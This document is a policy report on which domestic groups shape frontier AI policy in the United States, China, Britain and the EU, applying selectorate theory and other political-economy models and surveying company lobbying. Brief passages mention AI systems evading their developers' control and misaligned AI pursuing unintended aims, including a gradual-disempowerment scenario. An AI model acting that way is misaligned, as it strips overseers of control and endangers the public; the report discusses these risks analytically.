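# Which domestic constituencies determine national frontier AI policy: the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

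## Frontier AI policy, its decisions and the people who take them

Frontier AI policy is government policy on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It covers whether the state tests new systems before the public can use them, whether companies need permission to build or release them, who may buy the chips they run on, and what developers must disclose. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union have answered these questions differently.

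Part of the explanation is probably domestic. Leaders hold office with the support of particular people, whom political scientists call the winning coalition. This coalition is drawn from a larger selectorate, which is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. A policy that loses a leader the coalition's support is hard to sustain, whatever its merits. Technology firms, investors, militaries, security services, workers and voters all press their views on AI, or have views that a prudent minister would try to anticipate, but not all of them get what they want.

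### Three terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model learns from a very broad body of data and can do many different tasks. Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in mid-2026, and the US Commerce Department considered it consequential enough to bar foreign nationals from using it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on computing power. California's 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting the first training run and any later fine-tuning. A state department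 must review every year whether the threshold is still appropriate.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse AI or because AI systems act against human intentions. Misuse would include a small group using a model's expert help to make and release a biological weapon. The Californian legislators set a lower bar. Their act covers cases where a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Job losses and biased hiring software fall outside both definitions, however much they matter to voters,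 so a group can be angry about AI without wanting any policy that affects catastrophic risk.

A constituency is a group inside a country whose support a leader gains or loses by a policy choice. British technology executives, for example, protested in July 2026 when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was considering closing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*. A constituency can also influence policy without speaking up. In *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, Walker (1966) describes an argument from the theory he was criticising, that politicians anticipate how the public will react and fit policy to the "real or imagined preferences of constituents". A leader may therefore defer to a group while misjudging what it wants.

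### Six measures that could reduce the risk

From here on, this report counts a constituency's interests as favouring risk reduction if they push a government towards any of six kinds of policy, and as working against it if they push a government away from one.

1. Government testing before release means that state experts examine a new model for dangerous abilities before its developer offers it to the public. In the US the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI.
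2. Mandatory transparency and incident reporting oblige developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.
3. Licensing means that a developer may not train or release certain models without the state's permission, which the state can refuse.
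4. Controls on chips and security for model weights restrict who can obtain the means to build or run a frontier model. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that fix how a model turns inputs into outputs, so a thief who copies them has the model.
5. Limits or pauses on training cap the computing power that a developer may use, or stop the largest training runs for a time.
6. International agreements commit several states to any of the above, or to something narrower. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Asia Society counts this as the only concrete US-Chinese understanding on AI so far.

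The list classifies policies regardless of the motives behind them. A security agency may test models to learn new ways of breaking into foreign networks, and the testing may still reduce catastrophic risk. But motives tend to affect a policy's design. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the classified tests focus on cyber abilities. Asia Society's analysts worry that a process built for cyber defence will miss other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or models that act on their own. Some in the industry fear that the voluntary scheme is the first step to licensing, although the law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

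### Who formally decides

In the United States the president directs federal agencies by executive order, Congress passes laws, and the states may pass their own unless federal law overrides them (preemption). The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set the threshold at which a model falls under the new scheme, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CAISI has the deepest expertise in testing models but cannot block a release. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which gives them the power to investigate, use spending as leverage, legislate and block nominees, according to *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means...* (Franzen, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach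 to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) stresses that their AI bills must still survive a presidential veto. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls California the test bed for frontier rules.

In China, the Communist Party has authority over the state. The Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of men led by Xi Jinping, makes the biggest decisions, and its members have overlapping responsibilities for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China, with which companies must register generative AI services. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science and technology from the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministries and commissions for industry, economic planning and state security are each responsible for other parts of AI policy, and the military has its own channel to the top leadership. Asia Society describes this system as "fragmented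 by design" and finds that no body has clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models.

In the United Kingdom the prime minister and the cabinet decide frontier AI policy, and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually turn its decisions into law. Anyone who wants to change the policy therefore has rather few people to persuade. The prime minister can also reorganise departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that on 22 July 2026 Burnham broke up the science and technology department and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the state. The AI minister has a seat at the cabinet table, and in November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

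No single leader decides for the European Union. The Commission, its executive, proposes laws, and most need the agreement of both the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament. National leaders nominate the Commission's president, and Parliament votes on the nominee. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so national governments decide much of how their armies and intelligence services use AI.

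### What it means to determine a decision

These are the people who sign. Whether some constituency determines what they sign is another matter, and "determine" can mean at least three things.

Influence can mean getting a hearing. On the last Saturday of November 2026, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked both what governments should be doing, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Very few people get to advise a prime minister on that question, but the call is not evidence that he took their advice.

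It can also mean setting the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a researcher who sees a Commission proposal become law with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect. The groups may have shaped the text before the Commission approved it, and so had no need to lobby later. If they had blocked the idea at that stage, the researcher would have found no proposal to study.

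In the third meaning, which this report uses from here on, a constituency is decisive if it got its way on a decision despite opposition from other organised groups. Even getting its way can be difficult. The press reported the British technology executives' protest on 20 July, but two days later the government announced that it would abolish the department.

This report uses the demanding sense because someone can check it. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, complained that the popular belief that "they" run things can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the supposed rulers lose a vote, a believer can always reply that the real rulers are hidden behind them. A claim that AI companies were decisive on a particular bill is easier to disprove, because it specifies a decision and an opposing side, and the companies may turn out to have lost.

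This test can miss powerful companies. If a company is so important that ministers never propose anything it would dislike, it never has to win a fight and would score nothing. Nobody has a good idea how common this is. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, notes that little is known about how far groups get what they want without lobbying. A constituency that is "not decisive" may therefore still be powerful, so any evidence of agenda-setting deserves attention.

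### The inference problem

Even when a group gets the policy it wanted, something else may have caused it. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national AI law, arguing that it could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Companies selling AI in Britain would probably also rather have no such law, but that agreement alone doesn't show that they influenced the decision.

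Three accounts fit those facts. Reynolds may believe what he said and would have said it even if no company had contacted him. Lobbyists may have persuaded him. Or perhaps nobody lobbied and he feared that developers would withhold their models, in which case the companies had influence through what they were able to do. Dür calls this structural power, and his standard example is a government that adjusts its policy for fear of losing investment. The accounts differ on who determines British AI policy, but the outcome is the same in each. It would help to know what had happened inside the government since October, when the AI minister promised "We will legislate wherever necessary" in Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

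Putting numbers on the match does not remove the difficulty. Dür describes a method that the political scientists Schneider and Baltz applied to EU legislation. They compared a group's ideal policy, *g*, with the opening position of the responsible national ministry, *p₀*, and with the country's final position, *p₁*:

influence = |*g* − *p₀*| − |*g* − *p₁*|

Suppose AI companies want a policy at 1 on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict licensing). If the ministry first proposes 6 and the final policy is 3, the distance from the companies' preference falls from 5 to 2, so they score 3. They would get the same score if a finance minister who had never met them had forced the change to promote growth. If the ministry had guessed their reaction and proposed 1 from the start, they would score 0 despite getting exactly the policy they wanted.

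The main alternative is to trace how a decision was made by establishing what each group asked for, whom it met, how officials replied and what changed in the text. This method tends to err the other way, by understating influence, because much lobbying is private and a gap in the documents can look like an absence of influence. Interviews only partly fill that gap, since lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. Dür therefore recommends combining methods. There is a little step-by-step evidence for the June 2026 order, which officials reportedly edited in response to industry concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An edit that follows a complaint is better evidence of influence than a match between what a group wanted and what it got, but it is not proof. The administration already favoured voluntary arrangements with industry and might have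 cut the same lines unprompted.

The most informative cases are those in which organised groups wanted opposite things. If every group wants the same policy, its adoption fits any theory of who determines policy. If a chipmaker wants to sell abroad and a security agency wants to stop the sale, the government cannot satisfy both, and at least one theory will have predicted the wrong result. How much each side cared also matters. Dür notes that a group which succeeds on only a fifth of issues may have won all those that were important to it. The losers may also have achieved something, if the outcome would have been even worse for them without their efforts. Open conflicts are a biased sample, because they attract the most public attention. They reveal less about the technical details that officials settle with only a few companies.

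## Theories of whose support leaders need

A conflict between organised groups tests a theory only if the theory predicts who will win. The most general candidate is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It describes democracies, one-party states and monarchies with the same two numbers, which allows direct comparison of Washington and Beijing. Rival theories focus more on who gets their way on a particular rule than on who can remove a leader.

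### Selectorate theory

The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. S, the size of the selectorate, can be far larger than W, the size of the winning coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in who would succeed him, according to Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. Almost any Soviet citizen had a slight chance of rising to influence, so S was close to the whole adult population, but the leader needed the support of very few of them.

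Leaders win support by providing public and private goods. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as a monopoly, a bribe or an inflated contract, go only to members of the leader's coalition. Most policies provide both. An army, for example, protects everyone, but a government can also enrich its friends by giving them the army's contracts. A lower risk of catastrophe is close to a pure public good, since a government can hardly exclude anyone from it. An exemption from a safety rule is a private good for the company that gets it.

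The mathematics below comes from Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Each round, the leader has resources R. Public goods x cost p per unit, and every coalition member receives private goods g. Total spending is

M = p·x + W·g, where M ≤ R

and the leader keeps whatever is left. When W is small, generous private goods are cheap. As W grows, the W·g term grows with it while the cost of the public goods stays the same, so leaders of large coalitions shift their spending towards public goods.

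A challenger then makes a rival offer to some of the leader's supporters. The challenger can promise to spend all of R at once, and the leader can nevertheless survive on less. Once in power, the challenger will rebuild the coalition out of the people he or she likes best, and nobody knows beforehand who they are. A defector's chance of a lasting place is therefore only W/S, whereas a supporter of the current leader already has one. Leaving out a small term for personal liking, and rearranging, the leader survives if

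v(R, W) − v(m, W) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × [v(m, W) − u(m, W)]

- m is what the leader spends each round.
- v(m, W) is what that spending is worth to a coalition member when the leader chooses the best mix of goods. v(R, W) is the same thing for a challenger who spends everything.
- u(m, W) is the worth of the public goods alone, which is all that people outside the coalition receive.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is how much people value the next round compared with this one. The fraction δ / (1 − δ) adds up the weight of all later rounds.
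- 1 − W/S is the chance that the challenger drops a defector after winning.

The left side is a supporter's one-time gain from defecting, and the right side is what the supporter can expect to lose afterwards. The leader spends the smallest m that satisfies the condition and keeps R − m.

An invented example shows why a low W/S makes supporters loyal. Let R be 1,000, W be 10 and δ be 0.9, and let all spending be on private goods. If the selectorate has 20 members, a defector has an even chance of a lasting place, and the leader must spend about 182 to survive. If it has 1,000 members, the chance falls to 1 in 100 and the leader needs to spend only about 101. The leader can also spend less when supporters are patient. With δ at 0.5, the leader of the larger selectorate would have to spend about 503, because supporters would care less about losing future favours. Enlarging W removes the leader's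 advantage in two ways, since defectors become more likely to keep a place and each has fewer private goods to lose.

### What a safety measure has to be worth

The 2002 article gives a simple example of the choice between the two kinds of goods. The following version adapts it to AI, and all its numbers are made up.

A safety measure costs 500 and is worth 10 to every person in the country. The leader could instead split the 500 equally among the W members of the coalition. If there are 20 members, each gets 25 and would rather have the money, but if there are 100, each gets 5 and would rather have the measure. The two options are equal at W = 50, so a leader who wants to please the coalition prefers the measure only if W exceeds 50.

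The worth of a safety measure is itself a product of two things. If Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe and L is what the catastrophe would cost each person, the measure is worth Δp × L. The 10 might be a reduction of one percentage point in the chance of losing 1,000. For a measure that costs c, the condition is

W > c / (Δp × L)

If coalition members come to believe that the measure would lower the probability by only half a point, it is worth 5 to each of them and the threshold doubles to 100. This can happen without any change in the danger itself. A company that opposes a testing law therefore gains as much by persuading people that testing is half as useful as by proving that it costs twice as much.

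Read quickly, the formula suggests that governments with small coalitions will neglect catastrophic risk. But a catastrophe would kill the small coalition too, and its members have more to lose than their lives. Let K be the value of all the future private goods that the coalition as a whole would forfeit. Each member's stake is then L + K/W, and the leader prefers the measure if

Δp × (W × L + K) > c

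With the numbers above, the condition becomes 10W + 0.01K > 500. If K is 20,000, the threshold falls from 50 members to 30. If K is 50,000, the leader would choose the measure even with a single supporter. The leader's own stake also favors the measure when the coalition is small, because leaders with small coalitions keep the most for themselves and tend to stay in office longest.

So a government with a small W may still try to prevent disasters that would reach the people in charge. A lasting loss of human control over AI, for example, would end a ruling party's power along with everyone else's. For a cyberattack on provincial hospitals, which would not end the party's power, the original threshold of 50 applies, or a stricter one. Coalition members who expect to escape the harm put no value on preventing it. The theory therefore implies that small-coalition governments have good reason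 to act on dangers that they believe could destroy them, and much less reason to act on those that fall on outsiders. Foreigners are outside every coalition, so even a leader with a large W has no reason to count the benefit to them.

### The four systems

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* puts the winning coalition (W) at about half of the selectorate (S) for a directly elected president. For a Westminster-style prime minister, it is about a quarter, because the prime minister needs half the voters in half the districts. These fractions are idealised, and a candidate can win with less. In the three-way race of 1992, Bill Clinton won with 43 per cent of the vote and could have beaten George Bush with a little over 38.

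Suppose a testing regime costs $1 billion, divided equally among the people whose support a leader needs. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so a president who needs half of them has a coalition of about 78 million, and each member's share would be $13. About 29 million people voted in Britain that year, so a prime minister who needs a quarter of them has a coalition of about 7 million, and each share would be about $140. If China's leader needed the support of 200 people, a number chosen only for the arithmetic, each share would be $5 million.

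The United States and the United Kingdom are both so far above any plausible threshold that the difference between them hardly matters. Selectorate theory therefore can't explain much of the difference between their policies. It also doesn't easily explain why neither country licenses frontier models, if licensing is worth even a modest sum to voters. Either voters place almost no value on licensing, or something keeps leaders from acting on what voters value.

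A democratic leader's coalition may be effectively smaller than the number of voters suggests, because some people can deliver large numbers of votes or the money that wins them. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron in many Indian constituencies can deliver a bloc of votes, so a party has to satisfy the patrons and can neglect the voters themselves. They make the same point about Boss Tweed's New York and Mayor Daley's Chicago.

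The theory's prediction for the European Union depends on whether one counts only the people who choose the Commission president or also the voters behind them. If the president's selectorate consists of the national leaders and the members of the European Parliament, then the winning coalition (W) is a few hundred people at most, and the theory predicts that the president will govern by handing out favours. But those leaders and members have coalitions of their own at home, which run to millions of voters.

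On the theory's usual coding, China has a tiny winning coalition and a very large selectorate, though specialists disagree about who belongs to either. This combination should make supporters extremely loyal and also affect which safety measures the leadership is willing to adopt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term "coordination goods" for things such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which make citizens more productive but also help them organise against a government. Leaders with small coalitions often respond to a threat of revolt by restricting these goods. Among the six risk-reducing measures, public transparency and incident reporting come closest to being coordination goods, because news of a serious accident can lead to protests. Testing that reports only to the state does not carry this risk, so a small-coalition government might test its models thoroughly but publish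 very little.

### Objections to selectorate theory

The 2003 book supported its claims with many statistical tests, in which a larger W went with better health, higher literacy and faster growth. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found a serious mistake in these tests. W and ordinary measures of democracy are highly correlated (0.8), so a fair test has to include both and see what each adds. The book instead replaced democracy with the part of it that W could not explain. This attributed to W everything the two had in common, so its estimated effect was exactly the same as if democracy had been left out.

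Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the real democracy scores. Of 70 results, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. For instance, the book had found that countries with larger coalitions had larger government budgets, but the corrected estimate was that they had smaller ones. It had also credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

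*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) conceded the statistical point but defended the theory. It reported new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy and found that W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. That is a strong reply if W measures what it is supposed to. But the outcomes in dispute were things like schooling, vaccination and corruption, which people experience every year. Preventing a catastrophe that has never happened is a different sort of public good, so applying these results to it takes some extrapolation.

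W is hard to measure. The 2003 book used an index with only five possible values. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, built a finer index by averaging ratings of how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how easily people can form parties, and whether leaders are chosen through a family, an army or a single party. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, suggest adding up the population shares of the ethnic groups represented in government. These are reasonable substitutes, but none counts the people a leader needs or could show whether a president depends more on chip executives or on generals.

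A more basic objection is that the size of a coalition may matter less than who is in it. The theory assumes that all members of the selectorate have the same preferences, which Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, say "assumes away politics itself". Their evidence comes from East Asia. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly under narrow ruling groups that invested in education and infrastructure because they wanted industrial development. China and North Korea had identical scores for selectorate size (S) and winning coalition size (W) over almost the whole period, yet China began to grow rapidly while North Korea stayed poor. On their account, Chinese reformers kept the coalition about the same size but gradually filled it with officials who gained from reform.

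They also object that the theory underrates people outside the selectorate. Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million workers between 1997 and 2001, and the government often paid strikers their back wages while imprisoning the organisers. The model doesn't allow for this combination because it treats economic benefits and political freedoms as public goods that rise and fall together. This correction is important for AI because a small-coalition government that fears public anger over an AI disaster could provide real protection while suppressing discussion of the disaster, and the coding of W alone would not reveal that.

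*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), by the same two authors, is harsher. It questions whether the concepts of selectorate and coalition mean much in autocracies where no working institutions govern the succession, and calls the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding such regimes. This criticism seems fair when the theory is used to predict particular policies, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that leaders who answer to few people can safely neglect the rest.

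The objection that matters most for AI policy is that leaders rely on different people for different decisions. A president may need 78 million voters to stay in office, but if almost none of them would change their vote over the testing of AI models, the president can ignore them on that issue. Only a few dozen people might withdraw money, cooperation or expertise over it. In effect, W, the size of the winning coalition, then differs from issue to issue, and for frontier AI it could be small even in the largest democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues defend their uniform coalition as a simplification that preserves the central logic. That is reasonable for a theory of why leaders fall, but it makes sense to use other theories to explain particular decisions.

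### Rival theories

To see how the theories differ, suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require government testing of any frontier model before its release. The companies that build these models would bear the cost, and most voters tell pollsters they like the idea.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the voters may lose. Suppose the bill would cost each of five companies $100 million and benefit each of 50 million adults by $20. The total benefit is twice the total cost. But a company can justify spending several million dollars to stop the bill, while no voter can justify spending more than $20 to support it, and each would benefit anyway if others did the work. This is why small groups with a lot at stake organise, while large groups whose members each have little at stake usually don't. Olson's exceptions are large groups that offer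 members something they can't get otherwise, as some trade unions and professional associations do. On this theory the bill fails, and any influence workers have on AI policy will come through unions that already exist for other reasons.

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation typically ends up serving the regulated industry, because the industry can use the state's power to keep out competitors. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that the industry steers policy towards its own interest and away from the public's. On this theory, the bill may well pass with the largest companies' support if the tests are expensive enough to trouble a smaller rival, and its details should favour companies already in the market. Whether such a law reduces catastrophic risk is a separate question. A licence that only three firms can afford might make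 frontier AI easier to supervise, but the supervision could be worth little if those firms also write the tests.

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), thought that the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many, and that neither pattern was universal. The AI examples below are not his.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs are spread over many |
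|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other. Example: limits on chip exports that hurt chipmakers and help domestic buyers of scarce chips | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win quietly. Example: tax breaks for data centres |
| **Benefits are spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the policy needs a champion and often a scandal. Example: compulsory testing of frontier models | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on broad public opinion. Example: safety research paid for out of general taxation |

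Compulsory testing is in the entrepreneurial cell. Olson would predict that it normally fails, but it can pass if a politician or campaigner takes it up, particularly after a visible accident. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the classic American example. The table is difficult to use because people dispute which cell a policy belongs in. A company may present compulsory testing as a cost to every user of AI, while its opponents describe it as a small deduction from the company's profits.

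Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business influence depends mainly on public attention. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention. The key concept is salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they tell a pollster they prefer. When salience is low, politicians defer to the managers' expertise and little happens in public, but when it is high, politicians have to consider voters' reactions and the managers' advantages count for less. The testing bill would thus fail if voters were ignoring the issue and might pass if they were paying attention, even with the same companies spending the same amount against it.

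Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, looks inside the state, whereas the theories above concern pressure from outside. In one of Allison's models, policy results from bargaining among officials whose positions depend largely on the organisations they lead. In another, organisations mostly carry out their existing routines. A commerce ministry would favour exports and a defence ministry would favour control, whichever companies were lobbying. The fate of the testing bill would depend on which agency was in charge of it, and the tests would resemble the work that agency already did. The American testing order of June 2026, with its classified emphasis on cyber abilities, is at least consistent with this. A standard reply to Allison is that presidents choose the agency heads and decide whom to listen to, so a quarrel between departments may only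 show that the president has not yet made up his mind.

Several of these predictions conflict, so events can help show which theory fits better. If the largest AI companies lobby for a licence that would burden smaller rivals, that favours Stigler over a simple reading of Olson, which implies that they would resist the cost. If a scandal changes the outcome while the companies' lobbying stays the same, that favours Culpepper and Wilson over Stigler. Britain's transfer of its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 is a small test of Allison. If he is right, the institute's priorities should move towards the Cabinet Office's even if neither public opinion nor the industry's demands change. Selectorate theory predicts that a democratic leader would override the companies if millions of voters threatened to withdraw their support.

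### If states need their citizens less

The theories discussed so far assume that governments need many people, if only to vote, work, pay taxes or serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this need. States look after their citizens partly because they depend on their labour. If AI systems did most of the work, a state could live on revenue from AI and would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. AI might also give states more influence over what people think and do, making it harder for citizens to organise in response. This could happen without anyone planning it, and making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent it.

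The usual precedent is the rentier state, which relies on revenue from oil or other natural resources and has little need to tax its people. *Position* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and recommends that legislators tax tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Selectorate theory already has a place for this argument. A version of the budget in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) adds taxation. In the notation used above, it is

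R + N·r·φ(x) ≥ p·x + W·g

R now stands for revenue that needs no work from citizens. The second term is tax revenue from N residents, where r is the tax rate and φ(x) is what each resident produces given the public goods x. Cutting education or shutting down communications reduces the state's income if the leader relies mainly on this tax revenue, but has little effect on it if the leader relies on R. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders with income from oil or foreign aid were best able to survive threats of revolt. AI would move revenue from the second term to R.

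This argument has a gap, however. In the basic model, W depends on a country's institutions, so a leader who needs 78 million votes still needs them after the voters have lost their jobs. If W stays the same, a larger R obliges the leader to spend more on the coalition, because challengers can promise more. Citizens lose out only if somebody shrinks W. Leaders would usually like to do so, because their ideal is a small coalition and a large selectorate, such as a rigged election in which every adult may vote, but fear restrains some of them. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the risks that leaders faced in countries around the world, they found that leaders tended to enlarge the coalition when revolt was the greater threat and to shrink it when a coup was.

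AI could reduce leaders' fear of strikes and revolutions in two ways. A strike does not hurt a government that no longer depends on the strikers' work. And revolutions generally need the people who command the army and police to at least stay neutral, so a government that relied on automated weapons and surveillance would need to keep fewer people loyal. Under selectorate theory, the second way seems more worrying, because it directly reduces the number of essential supporters and could happen before AI replaces most workers.

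Critics have disputed the argument, and the oil precedent is weaker than some who cite it suggest. *Position* describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers spend part of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies, though citizens lack a say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. The resource curse mainly afflicts countries whose coalitions were already small, so AI revenue may be more dangerous to accountability in China than in the three Western systems.

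Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on an online forum, questioned whether a gradual, peaceful loss of power is bad at all. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is less reassuring for people who expect to lose influence as the aristocrats did, but without the aristocrats' land and savings.

Another reply, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value, but argues that power would then pass to a small number of business executives, owners of capital and government officials. It is hard to see how the people running the state and the top AI companies would also lose control unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend.

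That reply changes who loses and also affects who would want to prevent a catastrophe. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a small elite that controls what AI depends on, such as computing power and its supply chain. In the model, this elite stays better off than it was before AI, even if the AI is not aligned, until the AI is nearly independent of it. The rest of the population has no such protection. If the model is right, a coalition of such elites would share everyone's interest in avoiding the final disaster, but would experience little going wrong until very late.

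## What technology firms and investors ask for

Stigler's theory implies that the largest AI companies will ask for costly rules, while Olson's implies that they will resist them. Both theories can be tested against the companies' testimony, consultation responses, policy papers and the filings US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The companies also spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026).

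A company's silence about a policy is weak evidence that it is content, because some companies are afraid to complain. In June 2026, after the US government had restricted the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

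### Frontier model developers

Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights. They pay for chips and staff long before a model earns anything, so a delayed release is expensive, especially if a rival can release on time.

Anthropic asks for the most regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also supports export controls and cooperation with China on safety. Together, these proposals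 cover five of the six risk-reducing measures. The proposed law does not include licensing, and Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

The commercial reason for wanting a law that slows every developer is that one that slows down alone earns less than its rivals. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both slow down but only 8 if both race, because racing costs more and makes a ruinous accident more likely. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and its rival earns 16. Each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so they would both vote for a speed limit but wouldn't slow down without one. Anthropic described much the same problem to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it would pace itself only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month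 later, Anthropic went somewhat further and postponed training its next flagship model until January (*Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

A speed limit could also protect whoever is ahead if it caps how fast each company may improve, because today's ranking would then be likely to last. A cap on how capable any model may be would let followers catch up.

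OpenAI has changed its position on licensing. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In September 2026 Altman and Elon Musk of xAI both said they agreed with Amodei about slowing down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Supporting a bill that would bind them would be stronger evidence of their position than endorsing a rival's essay.

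Google, which owns Google DeepMind, asked the White House in 2025 for a single federal framework to replace differing state laws. It signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models but complained that European rules might slow AI down. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that sells the same model everywhere has good reason to prefer a single regulator to one in each market. In Britain, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that developers could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction.

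### Chipmakers and cloud companies

A chipmaker's revenue depends on who may buy its chips and how much computing capacity they build. Nvidia has therefore fought export controls hard, but has said much less about testing or transparency rules, which hardly affect its sales. A binding limit on training would affect its sales a great deal.

Cloud companies rent out computing power, and several also develop models or own stakes in developers. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licences both for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft could meet such a requirement more easily than a small competitor could. Cloud companies dislike chip export rules that stop them building abroad. In 2025 Google told the White House that the Biden administration's worldwide export limits put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. But cloud companies have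 less reason to object if a rule leaves more chips for them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed the bill, so the technology industry is not a single constituency on chip exports.

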